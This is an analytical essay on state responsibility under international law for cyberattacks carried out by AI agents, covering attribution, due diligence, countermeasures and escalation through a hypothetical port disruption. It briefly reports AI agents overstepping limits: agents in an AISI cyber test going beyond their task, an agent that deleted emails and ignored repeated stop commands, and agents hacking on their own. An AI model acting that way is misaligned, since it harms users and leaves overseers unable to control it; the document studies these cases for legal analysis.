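The importer is the easiest case. If she acted alone, A is not responsible for what her agent did, whether she was angry, she was careless or someone hijacked her agent. Her nationality makes no difference, and neither does the fact that the disruption suited A's government. A would also not be responsible if it had a law allowing its citizens to hack foreigners in self-defence, because the law would permit her conduct without giving her governmental authority. D could still object to the law itself.

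A would not necessarily be responsible even if she worked for the government. If she were a customs officer and ran the agent at home to collect her own furniture, she would be acting privately. But if she ran it at work, through her official account, to speed up a customs inspection, A would probably be responsible, even if her superiors had forbidden it.

A's responsibility is less certain when a volunteer's agent takes its targets from an official list. For example, A's digital ministry might post the port's internet address on a public channel and ask people to attack it, much as Ukraine's IT Army did with Russian sites. A volunteer's agent might then read the post and attack, even though the volunteer has no contract with the ministry and the ministry does not know he exists.

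D would argue that the post was an instruction under Article 8, which can cover volunteers whom a state recruits or incites without formally hiring them. A would reply that a message to the whole world is only encouragement, like Khomeini's calls to the students. But Khomeini did not name a particular operation, while the ministry gave an address and asked for an attack on it. An attack on a listed target is therefore probably A's act, although the leading cases do not settle this.

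State A would have a better defence if the agent had added a second port that it found itself. Either way, posting the list was the ministry's own conduct, and State D could complain about that without proving anything about the volunteer. The *Nicaragua* judges made the same distinction when they held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but not for most of what the contras did.

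A's responsibility for a contractor's attack depends on what the ministry asked the contractor to do. If A's defence ministry hires a company to take the booking system offline on a certain night, and the company uses an agent to do it, the attack is A's act under Article 8. If the ministry had only bought software from the company, A would not be responsible for an attack that the company launched on its own initiative. Even if A owned the company, D would have to prove that A had used its ownership to bring about the attack.

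Suppose instead that the ministry ordered a report on ships using the port, and the agent broke into the port's systems to get the figures. A state that gives private people lawful instructions is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. Lawyers ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A break-in to get exactly the figures the ministry wanted could be judged either way.

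Either of two further facts could make A responsible for the same break-in. If ministry officials had effective control of the operation, A would be responsible even if the company or its agent had ignored a particular instruction. If A's law had given the company governmental powers, such as the power to investigate foreign threats, Article 7 would make A responsible whenever the company used those powers, even if it exceeded its authority. D cannot see any of these arrangements from the port. It would face the same difficulty with a group like the students in Changsha, because a state's interest in their targets is not a legal ground for attributing their conduct to that state.

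In the fourth case the importer attacks the port out of anger, and A's president praises her on television. Praise alone does not make the attack A's act. But if the president also announced that the port would stay shut until D's navy left the strait, and ordered officials to keep the importer's agent running, A would be responsible, because that would be close to what Iran did in Tehran.

The militants held hostages for more than a year, which gave Iran's leaders time to take over. An agent may finish its attack in minutes, leaving nothing to take over. State A could still adopt the finished attack, and if it did so without reservation, there would be good reason to treat the attack as A's from the start. The capture of Adolf Eichmann, a fugitive Nazi official, may be a precedent. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized him in Argentina and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's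 foreign minister called the captors volunteers. If Israel adopted the capture afterwards, it does not matter whether they had acted under orders.

A government can adopt an act that it regrets, so A should word an apology carefully. "We accept responsibility for this attack" might count as adoption. It would be safer to express regret, offer help and state that the importer acted alone. The ICJ has been reluctant to treat political statements as admissions. In 2005, after a Belgrade television channel showed paramilitaries murdering six Bosnian Muslim prisoners near Srebrenica, the government in Belgrade issued a declaration. The judges decided that the declaration was political and not intended as an admission.

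Attribution is easiest in the last case, although nobody in government wanted the agents to do what they did. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes AISI as part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That makes it an organ of the state, and its staff were running the test as part of their official work. Under Article 7, the agents' conduct would still be attributable to Britain even though they had gone beyond the task.

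A human official's act can fall outside Article 7 if it is purely private, as when an off-duty soldier robs a shop. An AI agent has no private capacity in which to act, so if a state organ deploys it for official work, it is hard to see when its acts would stop being official.

But a wrongful act also requires a breach of an international obligation. AISI found no resulting harm, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that does little or no damage violates another state's sovereignty. Britain is among those that deny there is a separate rule against such violations in cyberspace. The agents' conduct was very probably attributable to Britain, but it probably was not a wrongful act. It might have been one if the malicious code had spread and shut down a foreign hospital.

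AISI admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This would matter in a negligence claim but not for attribution, because Article 4 applies whether or not a state organ was careful. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other people who were affected. A state that had committed a wrongful act would have to repair the harm in a similar way.

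### When the agent chose the target

In some of these cases a person or a ministry chose the port. An agent with a broader goal might choose it without anyone having mentioned it. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, provide a useful scale for such cases. It has five levels, according to how much the human decided when setting up the agent. Applied to the port, the instructions might be:

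1. Target, method and steps: "At two in the morning, use this flaw to crash this server."
2. Target and type of method: "Use some flaw in the login page to crash this server."
3. Target only: "Take this server offline."
4. Scope: "Disrupt bookings at this port."
5. Goal: "Hurt D's sea trade."

The scale was made for a different question in the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Saito and colleagues ask whether launching an agent and leaving it running counts as taking a direct part. They argue that the usual tests fail at the fifth level. A landmine or a computer worm carries out decisions that its user built into it, but an agent given only a goal makes the important decisions after its user has left.

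The same scale shows where Article 8 becomes uncertain. A state's instructions must relate to the conduct the victim complains about. Any of the first three instructions from A's ministry to the deployer would plainly cover an attack on that server. The fourth probably would too, since any booking server at the port is within what the ministry asked for.

With the fifth, A could truthfully answer that it had never mentioned the port. D would reply that A had asked for damage to D's sea trade, left the details open, and got what it asked for. D has the better argument, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by keeping its orders vague. D's argument would be weaker if the agent had attacked a shipping insurer in a third country, and weaker still if the ministry's goal had been lawful.

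D would find control harder to prove than instructions. Article 8 does not cover conduct that escaped the state's direction or control, and agents can escape control. Saito and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a user told an OpenClaw agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, without deleting any. The agent lost that restriction when it compressed its record of the conversation to save space. It began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut down the program. A ministry that works through a deployer can hardly control an agent that the deployer can't stop.

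Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that autonomy doesn't change how Article 4 or Article 8 applies, since neither depends on whether a human or a machine carried out the act. This is convincing for Article 4, where the only question is whether a state organ deployed the agent. It is less convincing for effective control under Article 8, which requires the state to have directed a particular operation. If the agent planned the operation and nobody supervised it, the state may not have directed it, and D would have to rely on the instructions that started it.

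Attribution depends on the deployer's connection to A, not on her intent. It therefore makes no difference to attribution that an importer wanted only an early slot and never meant to harm D. The law of state responsibility also has no general requirement of intent. Unless a particular obligation requires it, responsibility depends on what the state did.

Some obligations do require intent. The clearest example is genocide, for which Bosnia had to prove a specific intent to destroy a group. Many lawyers also think unlawful intervention in another state's affairs requires an intent to coerce that state. If A's transport ministry had deployed the agent to get an early collection slot, cancelling the bookings would be A's conduct. D might still struggle to show that this was an unlawful intervention, because the ministry wanted nothing from D's government.

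### Proposals for new rules

The most detailed recent proposals deal with agents that states deploy. Malik and colleagues' Tripartite Attribution Framework (October 2026) divides attribution into three levels. Technical attribution identifies whose system acted. Operational attribution uses a record of the deployment to identify the unit or commander that configured and activated the system. Command attribution establishes whether the commander who authorised the system knew or should have known what kind of action it would take, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent unlawful use.

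Establishing attribution at one level does not establish it at the others. Malik and colleagues consider technical attribution settled for NotPetya, a destructive 2017 worm that American prosecutors traced to the GRU, but they find no public record of who authorised its spread. The technical evidence for Stuxnet is strong, but no record of the order to deploy it has surfaced either.

The framework does not work well for a private deployer. At the technical level, investigators have to show that a state had effective control of the system, but D does not know whether the importer's agent was under such control. At the operational level, the closest thing to a deployment record is the conversation in which the importer gave the agent its goal. That might prove she deployed it, but she is not a state organ, so Article 4 would not make A responsible. At the command level, there is no commander,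 and the test comes from a rule on the criminal liability of individuals.

The framework lacks a test of the link between a private deployer and a government, and that link decides most of the five cases. Separating the levels would still help D. Its investigators could report that they knew whose agent had disrupted the port but not whether anyone had given her orders. A minister who read that would be less likely to treat a technical finding as proof against A.

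Malik and colleagues also propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. They examined six such bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today. The rule would not apply to private agents, but it might make a government's denial slightly more believable if outsiders trusted the committee to know what the government had authorised.

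Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language for the same kind of system. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for the harm it does within its authorised limits, even if no human chose the target. The state would escape only by proving both that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that it had kept enough control over the system. They measure control with a score between 0 and 1:

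control score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time to intervene + 0.10 × audit

For a wholly civilian target, the state would need a score above 0.98. The highest score among the eleven real operations that Nayak and colleagues examined was 0.66, so the defence would be almost impossible to use. They describe the weights as illustrative, and no court has adopted the threshold.

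The draft would not cover the importer, because its definition of a weapon requires a state's authorisation. For states, the defence could weaken the existing rule. Under Article 7, a government is already responsible for an organ that exceeds its instructions, however well the government supervised it. The draft would let a government with a very high score avoid responsibility in some of these cases.

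Other proposals concern the person behind the agent. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents should log which of the five levels each deployment falls under. These logs could show whether the importer had named the port, but someone running an agent at home could avoid logging. *Operational Agency* (2026), which concerns domestic law, starts from the premise that an AI system cannot bear responsibility and that its independence hides the human choices behind it. The paper proposes a way to trace those choices back to people.

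Domestic courts may already be able to deal with many accidents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a British legal taskforce concluded in July 2026 that English private law can generally handle harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce left open how to treat agents that carry out long tasks on their own and how to divide blame when several AI systems contribute to the damage. If those questions have workable answers, the port authority could sue the importer for the cost of the lost night, and D would have less reason to look for a state to blame.

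## What must the agent's home state do, and how may the injured state reply?

If the importer acted alone, the failure at the port was not A's act, but A may still have a duty to D. According to Chatham House (2026), most states that have published a view think a government must take reasonable steps once it knows someone is using its territory to harm another state. Lawyers call this due diligence. The United States, Britain and a few others deny that it is a binding rule in cyberspace. If they are right, D can answer A's inaction only with protests and other lawful pressure. If the majority is right, D may also suspend some of its own obligations to A until A cooperates.

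### Warships and mines

During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy bought ships from private builders in neutral Britain. The most destructive of them, the *Alabama*, left Liverpool in 1862 and spent almost two years capturing and burning American merchant ships. In a treaty of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed that a neutral government had to use "due diligence" to prevent such ships from being equipped in its territory or leaving it, and they sent the American claims to five arbitrators in Geneva.

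In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. According to their award, printed in Britain's official journal, The Gazette, a neutral owes diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. A British court at Nassau had cleared another ship, the *Oreto*, but the arbitrators held that this did not relieve Britain of responsibility, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Alabama Claims Award Text*.

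The leading modern case is *Corfu Channel*. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain suspected that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the International Court of Justice (1949) found the evidence too weak and never determined who had laid them.

The judges still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying them all would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts found in a test that lookouts could notice a blacked-out ship on a moonless night. The judges held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

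The judges would not presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But they thought the injured state could ask for an explanation, and that the government could not avoid giving one by saying it knew nothing. Because the injured state cannot investigate in another country, the judges also let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence left no reasonable doubt.

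A lookout cannot see an agent running on a rented server, so D would struggle to prove that A knew of it in advance. D's best course is therefore to tell A about the agent and then watch what A does.

### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that break international law. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains how a second report added detail to this norm in 2021. A state counts as knowing if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith". It should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

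The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats due diligence as binding law. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not letting anyone use its territory, or computer systems under its control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions from NATO's cyber defence centre, shows that governments are divided. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and many others, as well as the African Union, accept a binding duty to stop others from using a state's territory to do harm. They see the duty as a consequence of sovereignty, which gives a state sole control of its territory. Estonia argues that victims would be defenceless without this duty. Japan and the Czech Republic value the duty because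 it applies even when nobody can prove that a state was behind an attack.

The United States says it has not found the consistent practice, or the belief in a legal obligation, that customary law requires. Britain points out that states themselves called norm 13(c) non-binding. Israel objects to borrowing a rule from environmental law because a government can oversee a power plant that pollutes its neighbour, whereas private companies run most of cyberspace. New Zealand is not yet convinced that a binding rule exists, and Canada, which also treats the norm as voluntary, is still studying the question.

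Kenny (2023) makes the fullest case against a binding duty. He argues that due diligence only describes how carefully a state must carry out some other obligation. The *Alabama* arbitrators applied a treaty, and states never generally accepted their account of diligence. On Kenny's reading, *Corfu Channel* depended on the right of ships to pass through the strait. A cyber rule would therefore need its own support from what states do and what they believe the law requires.

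This reading of the cases is persuasive, but it is harder to reconcile with the number of governments that have since declared the duty binding, because such declarations are evidence of what states believe the law to be. Still, little state practice accompanies them so far, and Israel sees only voluntary cooperation between national computer emergency teams.

An answer may take years. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and the first report on it went to the UN General Assembly's legal committee in October 2026. Commission member Mario Oyarzábal agreed that it was too early to settle what kind of rule due diligence is (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026).

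The two camps are closer on what A should do. The United States says a state told of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address" it. Almost everyone would therefore expect A to act on a credible warning from D. The camps disagree about what D may do if A doesn't.

### What A, B and C would have to do

The duty applies only if the harm is serious. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic do not require physical damage, and the Czech Republic mentions interference with critical infrastructure. Shutting a port for a night, with ships waiting offshore, might qualify, but losing someone's place in a gym queue would not.

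A state must then know about the activity, be able to do something about it, and take the steps that a reasonable government would take. In the port case this might mean:

| State | Knowledge | Capacity | Reasonable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, where the server is | D reports the server's address | The hosting company can disconnect it | Have the server disconnected, keep its data, and trace the customer |
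| A, where the importer lives | B or D passes on her name | Police can question her and search her computer | Get her to stop the agent, investigate, and tell D the result |
| C, where the provider is | Someone finds out which model the agent uses | The provider can close her account | Ask the provider to cut off the agent and keep its records |

B has a duty even though neither the importer nor her victim is there. Norway considers it irrelevant whether an attacker is physically in a country or uses its machines from abroad. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down attacking servers without first establishing that any state was responsible.

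C's position is less clear. The harmful requests reached the port from B, and the provider in C only sent text to the server there. The Dutch position covers activities that use equipment or networks in a state's territory, which would probably include the provider's machines. Other governments refer to operations from or through a state's territory, and C could argue that no attack left its territory. The published positions, which date from 2019 to 2024, do not cover companies that serve models. If the importer ran an open-weight model at home, only A's obligations would be in question.

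Governments also disagree about what a state should have known. New Zealand would require actual knowledge. Norway would more readily hold a state responsible for missing something obvious, such as widely known malware, than for missing something new. Oyarzábal thinks better technology raises the standard for what a state should notice, but nobody expects A to inspect every resident's agent.

A might have to act earlier if it could foresee the harm. Ireland thinks a state that is aware of an identifiable risk must take feasible steps to prevent the harm. If thousands of A's residents were openly discussing how to send their agents against D's ports, A could not wait for D to complain before acting.

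Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to answer for an attack it failed to detect, but would expect it to respond once it knew. The state does not have to succeed in stopping the attack. If A's police reach the importer and she cannot stop the agent, A has probably done its duty by trying and by asking B to disconnect the server.

The duty is less useful against agents because they act so quickly. If the agent did its damage in ten minutes, the home state had nothing left to stop when D's message arrived. It can still investigate and share the results, but states have promised less on this. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim, and Switzerland would require help tracing an incident. Italy thinks a state should share relevant information but has no general obligation to do so.

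### Has the importer committed a crime?

D may well expect A to prosecute the importer. Prosecuting her should be straightforward if she told her agent to shut down the port. The law firm Alston & Bird argues in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) that American courts would probably treat such an agent as a tool for carrying out its user's intention. If a stranger had hijacked the agent, the stranger would be the obvious person to charge.

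Prosecuting her is much harder if she asked only for an early collection slot. Hacking offences usually require the defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally. By July 2026 no court had decided a criminal case under the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, about an agent that hacked on its own. Australian prosecutors also have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or change to data. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, thinks this could be difficult when a model acts by itself. One British offence also covers people who are reckless about disrupting a computer, but only if they know their actions are unauthorised.

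A user can't always escape liability by deliberately avoiding incriminating facts, because American law treats this wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. Alston & Bird expects courts to ask how foreseeable the break-in was, given the user's instructions and what the agent was known to be capable of. It would count against the importer if she had switched off safety controls or ignored earlier warnings. If she saw the cancellations and let the agent carry on, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case against her for whatever it did next.

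Civil courts can hold people liable with less proof of intent. California has barred defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that shopped in customers' accounts with the customers' consent but after Amazon had forbidden it. A judge found that Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Similarly, the importer's permission to use her own account might not protect her if the port had banned agents.

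So A might investigate honestly and still have nobody to convict. D could conclude that A is protecting the culprit, as Estonia concluded about Russia when it would not help investigate the attacks of 2007. Whether A has met its duty to D depends on whether it took reasonable steps, so an acquittal doesn't prove that A failed. If the *Alabama* arbitrators were right, an acquittal doesn't excuse a failure either. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law is moving towards judging cyber operations by their effects and by what was foreseeable. That would make A's obligations depend even less on whether the importer is guilty.

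### Protest, sanctions and courts

D's mildest options require no proof. It can protest, expel diplomats, stop aid or restrict trade, as long as it breaks no obligation to A. Such unfriendly but lawful acts are called retorsion. D can also freeze any assets the importer has in D. If A turns out to be innocent, D will have damaged relations needlessly but will not have broken international law.

D could also go to the UN Security Council, which can condemn a state for letting private attackers operate from its territory. According to Chatham House, the council had never adopted a resolution specifically about malicious cyber operations by March 2026, and a permanent member can veto one. An international court would need A's consent to hear the case.

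### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty or freezing another government's money. Under Article 22 of the International Law Commission's Articles, it becomes lawful towards a state that has itself committed a wrongful act. Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions:

- Article 49: D may act only against the responsible state, and only to make it stop or repair the wrong. The effects should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
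- Article 50: D may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's diplomats and embassies.
- Article 51: The measure must be proportionate to the injury.
- Article 52: D must first call on A to meet its obligations, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- Article 53: D must stop once A has complied.
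- Article 54: The Articles leave open how far states other than the victim may join in.

The United States, Britain, Japan and several other states have confirmed that states may take countermeasures against cyber operations, while Brazil, China and Cuba are more cautious. D could take them only in response to a wrongful act by A. If A did not order the attack, the only possible wrongful act is a failure of due diligence. France and Switzerland accept that such a failure can justify countermeasures. A state that denies that due diligence is a binding duty would have to say that A had done nothing unlawful. Even on the French and Swiss view, D should measure its response against the harm that A's inaction caused, which may be much less than the total harm done that night.

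The obvious technical response is to break into the server and disable the agent, but this raises another problem because the server is in B. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a countermeasure against one state does not excuse the breach of an obligation to another. If B's government had never heard of the agent, D would have no wrongful act by B to rely on. D also could not excuse an intrusion by saying that it needed evidence. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure proof. The International Court of Justice unanimously held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

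### Necessity

The injured state could plead necessity without showing that another state was responsible. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects, and a state cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the emergency.

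Britain did something of this kind in 1967, when the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Liberia had done Britain no wrong, and no state protested.

Several European states, the EU and Japan accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations. D might invoke it to disable the server in B if the port's failure was about to cut off D's medicine supply and nobody in B responded to its calls. D could not invoke it merely to shorten the queue of lorries, or after the agent had finished. B might also object that D contributed to the emergency by leaving the port's booking system open to anyone.

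### Self-defence against private attackers

D may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack. Disabling a booking system, with no deaths or physical damage, would almost certainly not count as an armed attack, but an agent making a port's cranes collapse on the people below might.

The classic case of self-defence began with private attackers. In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were using an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and lawyers still use his words as a test for self-defence.

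The raid also shows how such a quarrel can spread. In revenge, a private band burned a British steamer on the St Lawrence in 1838. When New York put a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, on trial for murder over the *Caroline* in 1841, Britain threatened war. The jury acquitted him.

Governments disagree about whether a victim state may use force against private attackers in a state that did not send them. Some say it may if that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed. Others require that the attack count as a state's act. France rejects the "unwilling or unable" test and holds that a failure of due diligence never justifies force.

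The word "unable" is troubling for AI agents because A could cooperate fully and still be unable to stop a program running on a machine that its police cannot find. Under the broader doctrine, the injured state could then lawfully attack A if the damage were grave enough and force were the only remedy.

### If D blames the wrong state

The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If D wrongly believes that A ordered the attack, D's countermeasure is itself a wrongful act, and D owes A reparation. The commentary makes no exception for an honest belief. A may then take countermeasures against D, under the same conditions. Using force by mistake would be far worse, because A could claim a right to defend itself.

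Suppose D finds the importer's name on the second day and asks A to question her and report within 24 hours. A's police need a warrant, and its foreign ministry replies that the government ordered nothing and is investigating. D has heard such answers before, and on the fourth day, with no report from A, D freezes money that A's central bank keeps in D and promises to release it once A cooperates and pays for the damage.

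D's lawyers approve the freeze. They regard due diligence as binding, and they note that the harm was serious, that D told A about it, and that A has said little in its defense except that it didn't know. The freeze is reversible, and D announced it and offered talks.

A's lawyers disagree at almost every step. Like the American government, A does not accept that the duty is binding in cyberspace. Even if it were, A argues, the police were moving as fast as its courts allowed. A therefore maintains that it had done nothing wrong and that the freeze was unlawful. It demands that D lift the freeze, offers to negotiate, and then suspends an agreement that lets D's airlines cross A's airspace. D sees the suspension as a second wrong, because a state has no right to retaliate against a lawful countermeasure.

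The two governments could disagree without either of them lying. The importer's records could show whether A gave her orders, but even if the governments agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about whether due diligence is binding and whether four days was long enough.

If D acted in secret, A might not know there was a legal argument to answer. Chatham House notes that states often take cyber countermeasures covertly and rarely call them countermeasures in public. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that a state does not always have to warn its target before taking countermeasures. If D quietly disabled a network at A's transport ministry, officials there would find a failed system, a trail of foreign servers and no explanation, as the port authority did on the first night.

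## How often do states retaliate, and what makes it more likely?

A government in D's position would usually do less than the law allows. States often attack each other's computers, and the victims have mostly replied with protests, sanctions, criminal charges or limited cyberattacks of their own. There is no clear public case of a state using armed force against another state because of a cyberattack alone. But nearly all of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks by governments, outside an acute crisis. A private person's agent might do something that a careful government would avoid, and do it during a crisis.

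### The record between rivals

*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states, which made up 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 active rivalries had involved any cyber conflict, and the incidents were mostly limited in scale.

A later version of the data, used in a Cato Institute paper, contains 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. More than half were espionage, 89 were disruptive, and 35 did more serious damage. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that Valeriano and his colleagues found that rivals tended to respond only to the milder incidents, and that most responses were tit for tat.

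Healey and Jervis add that no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with armed force. If each of the 124 operations that disrupted or damaged something had the same chance, p, of provoking an armed reply, the chance that none did so would be (1 − p)^124, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 2.4 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about one armed reply in 40 attacks. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, but the data alone can't establish this.

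The data also omit whatever governments kept secret. Healey and Jervis point out that very few people know both which attacks their country has suffered and which it has carried out, so an attack that looks unprovoked may be retaliation for a secret one.

### The strongest known responses

In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Healey and Jervis call this the main publicly known case of an armed response to cyberattacks, but they note that Hamas is not a state and that the building was empty because Israel had given a warning. The strike also added little to the violence, because it came during several days of heavy fighting, when rockets were already falling on Israel and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Gaza.

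Albania gave the strongest diplomatic response. In July 2022 a cyberattack shut down many of its government's online services, and a group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility. Albania investigated for several weeks with American help and concluded that Iran was behind the group. On 7 September it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave. No country is known to have done this over a cyberattack before. Iran denied involvement. Within days another attack disrupted Albania's border-control systems.

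Albania and Iran were already on bad terms because Albania shelters an Iranian opposition group. Albania also had seven weeks to investigate. Australia, which had no quarrel with the United States, treated the Medicare breach as a matter for OpenAI.

### Why replies are usually mild

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. The Saltzman Institute summarises their case as four mechanisms that follow from the nature of cyber weapons. In Healey and Jervis's account, the obstacles are these:

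- A government may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when a crisis breaks out.
- The effects are uncertain and often small.
- An attack reveals the flaw it relied on, which the victim can then fix.
- Few military responses seem appropriate to a cyberattack.

Agents could weaken the first of these. To disable something in A, D would need a way into A's networks, and finding one has often taken months. With agents like those the students in Changsha used, a government could prepare to retaliate much sooner, before its investigators had finished.

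Public opinion may also restrain states. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Healey and Jervis report that people considered the destruction of a power plant less severe if hackers had caused it and were much less willing to respond with force. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the strip of land cleared to stop a forest fire from spreading.

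The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a smaller study that supports the same conclusion, a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to go on the offensive.

Cyberattacks can replace violence, an effect Healey and Jervis call a pressure release. In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently.

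In the port case, a secret cyberattack by D would work less well as a pressure release, because A's government would not know what D was retaliating for. Iran knew it had shot down the drone, so it could see the cyberattack as a restrained reply.

### A nuclear crisis, played 115 times

Surveys take a few minutes and ask people to decide alone, whereas *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a three-hour wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Many of the players had military, government or industry experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

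The researchers varied what each team knew about the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Some teams had a secret way to disable the neighbour's system (an exploit), some learned that the neighbour could disable theirs (a vulnerability), and others had both or neither.

| The team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
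| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Only an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Only a vulnerability | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerability mostly made players cautious, and the teams that were confident in their own cyber weapon took greater risks. Many theorists had expected the vulnerable teams to strike early, for fear of losing control of their weapons. Each group had about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is only about six teams and the exact figures mean little. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, which is more telling.

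A government that discovers a weakness in its systems may hold back, which is mildly good news for D's neighbours. But the players' remedies were alarming, because several vulnerable teams let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons or made the launch automatic. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the control system. Under that order, a stray agent that disabled the system could set off a nuclear launch without a decision by the head of state.

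Players always knew who their enemy was, so the game did not test a mistaken accusation. No opponent responded to their moves, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. The game is better evidence about how leaders prepare for a cyberattack than about how they react to one.

### Could a crisis reverse the pattern?

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have calmed conflicts so far, but they argue that this may be due more to the period than to the technology. Since the Cold War, the main cyber powers have mostly avoided fighting each other by any means. In a crisis that threatened war, they expect cyber operations to escalate conflicts rather than calm them, a reversal they call the escalation inversion.

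Healey and Jervis argue that the side that attacks first in cyberspace appears to gain an advantage, and that secret access to an enemy's network may stop working at any time. A government that expects war therefore has a reason to use its cyber weapons early, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to treat any intrusion as the start of an attack. They also see a risk in the survey evidence, because if Americans take cyberattacks less seriously, an adversary may be tempted to try one.

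*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how preparations for a cyberattack could escalate a crisis between the United States and China. Before a major cyberattack, hackers have to break into the target's systems and set it up, which the victim can hardly distinguish from ordinary spying. A government that found such an intruder might expect an attack and use force first.

Two ideas from engineering, gain and lag, help to compare the optimists' case with the pessimists'. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) uses them to describe a conflict as a feedback loop. Gain is the size of each response relative to what provoked it. An exchange soon dies out if every reply is half as strong as the last move, but if every reply is one and a half times as strong, the fifth is nearly eight times as strong as the original act. Lag is the delay before the other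 side visibly responds. After a long lag, the recipient may not connect the response with anything it did and may see it as a new attack.

Even if D responds quickly, a private agent could have the same effect as a long lag, because A's government did nothing it could connect with the response.

As of March 2025, Healey and Singh saw conflict steadily intensifying within cyberspace but not escalating beyond it. They think AI could raise the risk by helping attackers or lower it by finding and repairing flaws. The inversion is plausible but still lacks a clear example, and recent wars offer only a partial test of it. In 2025, for instance, neither India nor Pakistan publicly cited hacktivism as a reason for a military strike.

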